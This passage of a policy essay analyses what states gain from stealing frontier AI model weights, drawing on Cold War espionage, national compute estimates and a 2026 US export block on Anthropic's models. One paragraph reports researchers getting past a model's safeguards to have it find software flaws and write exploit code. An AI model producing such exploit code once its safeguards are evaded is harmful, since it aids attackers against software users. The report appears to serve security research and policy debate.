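Memory chips show the strain more clearly. In November 1986 the head of East Germany's Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information and samples in 1988, but by then Japanese companies were mass-producing one-megabit chips. Macrakis says the effort needed far more spying and smuggled equipment than earlier projects. A sample doesn't reveal how to make the chip cheaply or with few defects.

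An atomic bomb from 1949 was still a terrible weapon ten years later, so a two-year head start on the bomb kept its value. Computer designs advanced every few years, so a copied computer was out of date almost as soon as it worked.

### Whether modern technology is harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. They say weapons have become far more complex since the late nineteenth century, and that this outweighs the help imitators get from globalisation and hacking. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that countries that are behind have an advantage, because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

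Imperial Germany, a rising power before the First World War, built battleships that matched Britain's Dreadnought, then the most advanced in the world. China, also a rising power, has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive spying and enormous foreign investment and trade.

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady for The Diplomat, two researchers explained why stolen designs may not be enough to reproduce a modern weapon. Such a weapon has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a tiny error, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly misplaced cooling hole, can destroy it. Stolen designs may be out of date or omit how to make a material and fit the parts together. Much of that knowledge is tacit, learned through experience and never written down. It is also spread across so many people that recruiting one key engineer would not be enough.

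Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) replied to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, and Gilli and Gilli answered them there. In the interview, Gilli and Gilli said the most common objection they met came from political scientists, who thought a sufficiently determined state would find a way. They replied that determination can't replace experience. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, and its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

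Gady also objected that a country can counter an expensive weapon without copying it. A long-range anti-ship missile costs about a million dollars or less, while an American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that China was also building carriers and jet fighters, which suggests that its leaders did not think missiles were enough.

China has since done better than the interview suggested. By 2021 it was displaying stealth fighters with Chinese engines. This fits the paper's claim that catching up takes decades of practice, but it also shows that a country willing to practice that long can catch up. The soundest part of its argument is that stolen designs did not let China skip the years of learning.

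### Recent thefts from American companies

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines publicly known cases of espionage against American companies since the 1990s, about 80% of them for China's benefit. Within five years, revenue and research spending at companies that lost secrets fell by about 40% relative to others in the same industry. Companies where the attempted theft failed saw no such decline, which suggests that the theft itself did the damage.

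The effect on the country that did the spying is harder to assess. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exports rose as a result. They treat this result with caution because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. The figures are also not very stable, since a draft from three months earlier (Kao and Tadepalli 2025) put the fall in American exports at 60%.

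Exports may also be a poor measure of the benefit. The study covers only discovered thefts, and a company whose product is known to be stolen is likely to face lawsuits if it sells abroad. Chinese companies could have used the secrets at home, or the government could have used them in weapons, without affecting trade.

Kao and Tadepalli also found in their 2025 draft that victims lost most in industries that spend relatively little on research. They attribute this to secrets losing their value sooner in fast-moving industries. AI companies spend a large share of their money on research, so by this reasoning a theft should do less lasting harm to one of them than to a paint manufacturer. The thief should also benefit for less time, though the economists did not measure that.

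### Why running stolen weights is easier

Nearly all of these thieves had to make something from the information they got, while stolen weights are ready to run. The tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe went into training the model, and the thief can benefit from it without understanding it. Copying the weights also introduces no defects, since the copy is exact, unlike a copy of a turbine blade, which always differs slightly from the original.

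A closer parallel is the American B-29 bomber. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet Union kept them. Soviet pilots were soon flying the aircraft, but engineers needed about two years from Stalin's order to get a copy into the air, even with complete originals to take apart. A state with stolen weights can likewise use the model without knowing how to build one. It can also run as many copies as its chips allow, without having to manufacture each one as the Soviet Union did with the bomber.

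The silkworm eggs resemble weights even more, because they were a finished product that multiplied. Byzantium still needed mulberry leaves to feed the worms, much as a thief needs accelerators to run stolen weights. Similarly, the bloc's copies of IBM computers ran American software without anyone having to rewrite it, and the hard part was building enough computers.

A state needs much less absorptive capacity to start using stolen weights than it did in any of the Cold War cases. The benefits should also come sooner. East German factories needed years to turn reports into higher output, while a hacking team could use a stolen model within a month or so. The finding that spying helps most near the frontier therefore matters little for this kind of use. It matters more for spreading the model through an economy, which requires competent offices and companies that can change how they work.

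### Why building the next model is not

A state that wants to build a successor to a stolen model is in much the same position as the Soviet physicists or the engineers at Zeiss. It has an excellent example of what it wants but must supply everything else itself, including the know-how that the weights don't contain. That know-how matters as much for AI as it does for jet engines.

The atomic bomb suggests that theft can speed up a strong programme, and the two years saved gave the Soviet Union two extra years as a nuclear power. AI developers, like computer makers before them, compete with rivals whose products keep improving, so a state that saves six months by stealing a model gets one that the leaders will overtake within months.

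AI engineers have some advantages over the people who copied jet engines. They can test a change to a model in days, cheaply and safely, so they can gain experience faster. They can also practise on open-weight models, as Cursor did. If tacit knowledge about AI spreads this easily, the stealth fighter case understates how much a state could gain from stolen weights.

The East German figures probably overstate what theft would earn today. East Germany was under an embargo and often could not buy the technology at any price, so almost everything its spies brought home was better than what it could get otherwise. A state today can download a model that is a few months behind the best. The East German figures would be a better guide if companies stopped publishing weights and governments cut off access to closed models. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*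 lists the embargo, the planned economy and changes in spying methods as reasons for caution, but says the results will probably remain relevant to countries with strong central governments.

East Germany also stole continuously. Its informants sent more than 8,000 reports a year for two decades, and the estimate based on informants who stopped reporting suggests that an industry suffered when it no longer received their reports. A weights file is worth far more than a single report, but a state that steals one gets nothing further unless it can steal again.

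Theft could crowd out domestic AI development too. A ministry that can use a stolen frontier model has little reason to wait for a weaker domestic one, so the domestic developer loses customers, funding and the feedback that would help it improve. Free foreign models can have the same effect. T-Tech's success with Alibaba's model must have made some people ask why Russia trains its own models.

Unlike a stolen blueprint, a stolen model can also do some of the research itself. That might make up for the loss if the state has chips to spare for experiments, since chips that are running agents can't train other models at the same time.

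## Theft and domestic building compared for three kinds of state

A state's gain from a stolen model depends largely on its chips and researchers, whether suppliers will sell to it, and how much foreign goodwill it could lose. Three kinds of state that might find themselves outside a joint project differ widely in these respects. China has its own AI companies and many chips. Russia has skilled engineers, but sanctions leave it with few chips, and Iran is in a similar position. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and can buy American chips legally.

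### What building costs

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly, according to the trade magazine R&D World. That rate of nearly $20 billion a year is far more than the cost of developing one leading model, because it also covers research staff, failed experiments and several new models a year. Including the cost of running models for customers, which is separate from R&D, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

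In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey examine what states without leading AI companies can realistically build. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that caught up this year would have to spend several times as much to keep up next year. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to frontier models of its own.

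Following the leaders is much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over comparable 12-month periods. Z.ai later made GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, though the company's budget has probably grown a lot since that period. Denain and Wu suggest that followers might need less because they can read the leaders' papers, pick up rumours, train on the leaders' outputs, or simply learn that something is possible.

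So a state with a competent laboratory can already avoid most of the leaders' costs without stealing weights, if it accepts a model some months behind. That makes $20 billion a year the wrong figure to compare with the cost of a theft.

Nobody publishes the cost of a top-priority espionage operation. For a rough comparison, suppose that stealing a model and getting it running costs $200 million, about what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year. The same money would rent between 7,600 and 15,000 chips for a year at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

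### China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to NVIDIA's H100. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. The estimate is the sum of four sources.

| Source of China's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 |
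| Smuggling | 452,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

There are 1.8 million chips inside China, or 9% of the world total of about 20 million. This is close to China's share of the computing power added since 2022, which was about 10% according to customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so one American company had about as large a share as all of China.

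China could not safely run a stolen American model on chips rented from a foreign owner, who might notice. The 1.8 million chips in China would still be about 15 times the number needed to run a million agents in the worked example. But Chinese companies are already using those chips, so the stolen model would have to displace other work.

China would gain more than most thieves in the first month after a theft, because its engineers build and serve some of the largest models in the world and could probably get a stolen one working within weeks. The gain would be greatest in hacking, where open-weight models trail by four to seven months. Chinese users would notice little difference in ordinary office work or programming, since the best Chinese model was only two months behind when Moonshot released it.

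After one year, China's own companies would have published better models than the stolen one. The state would keep what it had achieved by then: break-ins, stolen documents, training data and a little extra research. By the earlier estimate, a released model would have added half a month to two months of ordinary research. Another $200 million for a laboratory like Z.ai might well do more, if it could get the chips. China would also gain more from the leaders' methods than a weaker country would, because it has the chips to apply them.

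After three years, a single stolen set of weights would matter little compared with the number of chips China had, and its prospects for getting them are poor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is more optimistic about China and assumes that its share of the world's AI computing power will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

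China also has a lot to lose if the United States discovers the theft. Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's count, and controls on renting them are weak. Proof of the theft would give Congress a strong reason to end those rentals. Losing access to a million chips would outweigh a few months' lead in hacking.

### Russia and Iran

There is no reliable public total for Russia's AI chips. In 2021 the technology company Yandex had three machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which together used 3,776 NVIDIA A100 chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Russia has surely smuggled in more since then. But by Epoch AI's figures, only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and that includes Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf as well as Russia.

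Suppose Russia used those 1,200 H100-equivalents for nothing but training for a year, at 40% of their maximum speed. They would perform about

1,200 × 0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than 1% of the compute *AI 2027* assumed for Agent-1, but five times what it takes to train the example model on another 5 trillion tokens. Even this small stock of chips would let Russian engineers adapt someone else's frontier model in about ten weeks, though it would not be enough to build their own.

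Theft therefore helps Russia most in the first month. The leading American companies do not sell to Russia or Iran, so paid access is not a serious alternative. A hacking team needs only 16 chips, which either country could obtain. A model stolen one month after release would keep the team ahead of the free models for one to 4.5 months. Both countries also have less to lose than China, because they are already under heavy sanctions and have no legal supply of American AI chips to protect.

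The same $200 million could pay for a lasting programme based on free models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running capable models at home for government and critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, tuning a model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and employing people who can test and adapt models costs tens of millions a year. Russia would pay more because it has to smuggle the chips, but after one year it would have a working service and could replace the model whenever a better one appeared. By then, a thief with one stolen model would have switched to the free ones too, except perhaps for weapons research, where an old model remains useful.

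After three years of building AI at home, Russia would have more experienced engineers and a model well behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". Russia's model would probably be older than that, but it could still be useful for secret work because Russian engineers would know what went into it.

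Iran has a smaller AI industry, so it would find it harder to get an unusual model running and would gain even less from using it for research. It could still use the model for a few operations.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that is enough power for about 2.8 million to 3.8 million chips, or as many as all of China has now. Most of the campus has not been built yet, and American companies will use much of it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s to G42, the leading Emirati AI company.

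In the first month, a stolen copy of a released model would give the Emirates little they could not buy, apart from privacy and freedom from safeguards. They would also have to wait for engineers to set the model up, whereas customers can use the original from release day. An unreleased model would be more useful, especially for hacking.

The Emirates would also risk far more than Russia. They accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China to get their chips, and the United States could stop deliveries if it caught them stealing. Many other states are in this position. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American.

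The Emirates have the money to build AI at home but are short of experienced researchers. They have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, which would pay for more than seven years of research and development at Anthropic's current rate. Experienced researchers are scarce and expensive. Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than it spent on running its models. A rich state may find hiring easier than it used to, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

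After one year, a new Emirati laboratory with Z.ai's budget could probably adapt open-weight models well, as the K2-Think team did on a smaller scale. After three years, it might be training competitive models from scratch, a few months to a year behind the leaders, though this is a guess. The laboratory would still need American chips, but its staff could train more models. By then, a model stolen at the start would have been out of date for more than two years.

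A mid-sized state with less money has cheaper options. India supports Sarvam and uses its Indian-language models in health and education. Japan pays for a few domestic models as a fallback.

### The result by aim

| Aim | China | Russia or Iran | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few high-stakes uses | **Complements** its own models, with a lead of some months in hacking | **Replaces** building for a few months, until free models match the stolen one | **Adds little** unless the model is unreleased or the work must stay hidden from the provider |
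| Wide use | **Adds almost nothing**, since its own models are nearly as good | **Adds almost nothing**, since free models can use the same few chips | **Adds almost nothing** to paid access, and endangers the supply of chips |
| Catching up | **Complements** its laboratories slightly, and stolen methods would help more | **Adds almost nothing** without chips for experiments | **Adds little** without more researchers, who could learn from open-weight models |

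Theft replaces building in only one of the nine cases, and only while the stolen model stays ahead. Repeated theft would make the top row more favourable to all three states but would help much less in the other two rows. If free models stopped being available altogether, theft would be more worthwhile in all nine cases, though a shortage of chips would still hold Russia and Iran back.

### The block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

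Paid access is a better option than theft for the United Arab Emirates as long as someone is willing to sell it, but the United States showed in June 2026 that it could stop sales quickly.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both models. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, as Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

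Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the flaws, and all of them could write the demonstration, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from using an ability they could already get from a model they could download.

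On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The Commerce Department can still withdraw access at its discretion (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

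G7 leaders met in France during the block. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify after such a warning (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

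France reacted most strongly. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, as Kim reported in *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026). Macron was still trying to get access to the American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving access to "trusted partners", and Macron told reporters that he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

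Other governments also wanted both better access and less dependence. After the order ended, the European Union was still asking Anthropic for Mythos. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than have them imposed.

### What a government could do about the next block

Theft would have been a poor response to the June order. A state that began planning a theft on 12 June would almost certainly not have had a working copy by 30 June, since setting up the model alone might take a month. Only a state that had already stolen the model could have used it during the block. Most users could manage for 18 days with an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's, although companies that had built Fable into their work had to stop mid-task.

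A long block on all the best American models would be more serious. For most purposes, a country could fall back on an open-weight model about three months behind those models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models for this reason.

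Open-weight models also carry a political risk. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US officials accused it of copying Fable and suggested restricting access to Chinese models, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Moonshot denied the accusation. China could also stop its companies from publishing weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights, along with machines that can run them. Those copies would become outdated, as stolen ones do, so they would protect a state for only a limited time if all the companies stopped publishing.

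Woodward and Rogoyski compare the block to the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Even its European allies would not rely on American assurances. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars to build or restore their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou.

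The comparison gives states a reason to build something, but not necessarily a frontier model. A navigation satellite does the same job for many years, and Galileo stays useful even if GPS improves, but a national frontier model would need an expensive replacement every year. Data centres, trained staff and the ability to run and adapt any model keep their value longer, and a mid-sized state can afford them. For cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that an older domestic model is only "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

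The block strengthens one argument for theft. If the United States keeps its best hacking models for itself and a few partners, other states cannot buy them, and free models are furthest behind in hacking. But an ally that stole them would risk its whole relationship with the United States for a few months' advantage. Russia and Iran already could not buy American models before June, so the block changed almost nothing for them.

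### How a joint project could weaken the free alternative

All of this assumes that companies keep publishing good open-weight models. A joint project might change that by absorbing the companies that make them or hiring their best researchers. It might also keep its best models private and sell nothing to outsiders, which would deprive other developers of its models' answers to train on.

The table below uses the earlier calculations to show how much this would matter. The middle column assumes, as before, that the theft happens one month after release and set-up takes a month. The right-hand column extends the earlier estimate of the research gained, which assumes the thief has the model running on release day.

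| Open-weight lag | Months ahead of free models | Months of ordinary research gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 10 | 6.2 |

If the lag is four times as long, the research gain is more than ten times as large, because the thief has the better model for longer and the gap in quality is also wider. At a lag of 12 months, a state with plenty of chips could make good use of a stolen model in its own laboratories.

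Whether open-weight models fall further behind the closed frontier depends mainly on China. Chinese companies make the best ones, and the leading American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026. If the United States and its allies set up a project without China, Moonshot and Z.ai could keep publishing their models, and might have even more reason to, because free models would win them customers in the excluded states. The free alternative to stolen weights would survive, and China, the state best able to use stolen weights, would remain outside the project.

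If China joined the project, its companies might stop publishing. A stolen model would then be much more valuable to the states left out, but very few of them would have enough chips to use it widely or to build a successor. Russia would still want one for hacking. States such as the Emirates would also have a stronger motive to steal one than they have now, particularly if the project refused to sell them access.

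### Whether a joint project would be easier to steal from

A project with more member governments could have more copies of the weights, more staff and more networks to defend. In the wartime atomic bomb project, for example, Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission and described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on British security checks, which had missed how committed a communist he was. A member government could also leave the project and keep its copy of the weights, so it would not need to steal them.

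The opposite argument is that a single project could protect its weights much better than several competing companies do. The two leading American developers reportedly still have security at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. A joint project could use governments' classified intelligence about attackers, vet its staff thoroughly and keep its most valuable models at a few purpose-built sites. It would also face less pressure from competitors to cut corners.

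Some invented numbers can help show when each argument holds. Suppose four companies each have a 20% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If a joint project keeps its weights at one site with a 5% risk, the chance falls to 5%. If ten members each hold a copy at a site with the same 5% risk, it rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If one of those ten sites instead has a 20% risk, like the companies, it reaches 50%.

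On these numbers, even the ten-member project is safer than the four companies, but most of the benefit comes from keeping the weights in very few places. A thief who got into the single site might take more, since the project would hold the combined work of several companies.

Members could all use a model held at one site, as customers of closed models do now. After June 2026, though, many governments would hesitate to depend on a model that the host country could switch off, and would ask for their own copies of the weights. The project would have to choose between reassuring its members and protecting the weights, unless it could make a cut-off difficult in another way, such as by putting two or three sites in different countries under joint control.

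The project could also make theft less attractive to outside states by selling them reliable access to its current models, which would leave them little reason to steal one for ordinary use. If it also published each model's weights six months after release, a stolen model could stay ahead of the free ones for only about that long. But publishing would spread any dangerous abilities those models had, so the project might have to withhold some of them, and a hacking unit or weapons laboratory would most want to steal the withheld ones.
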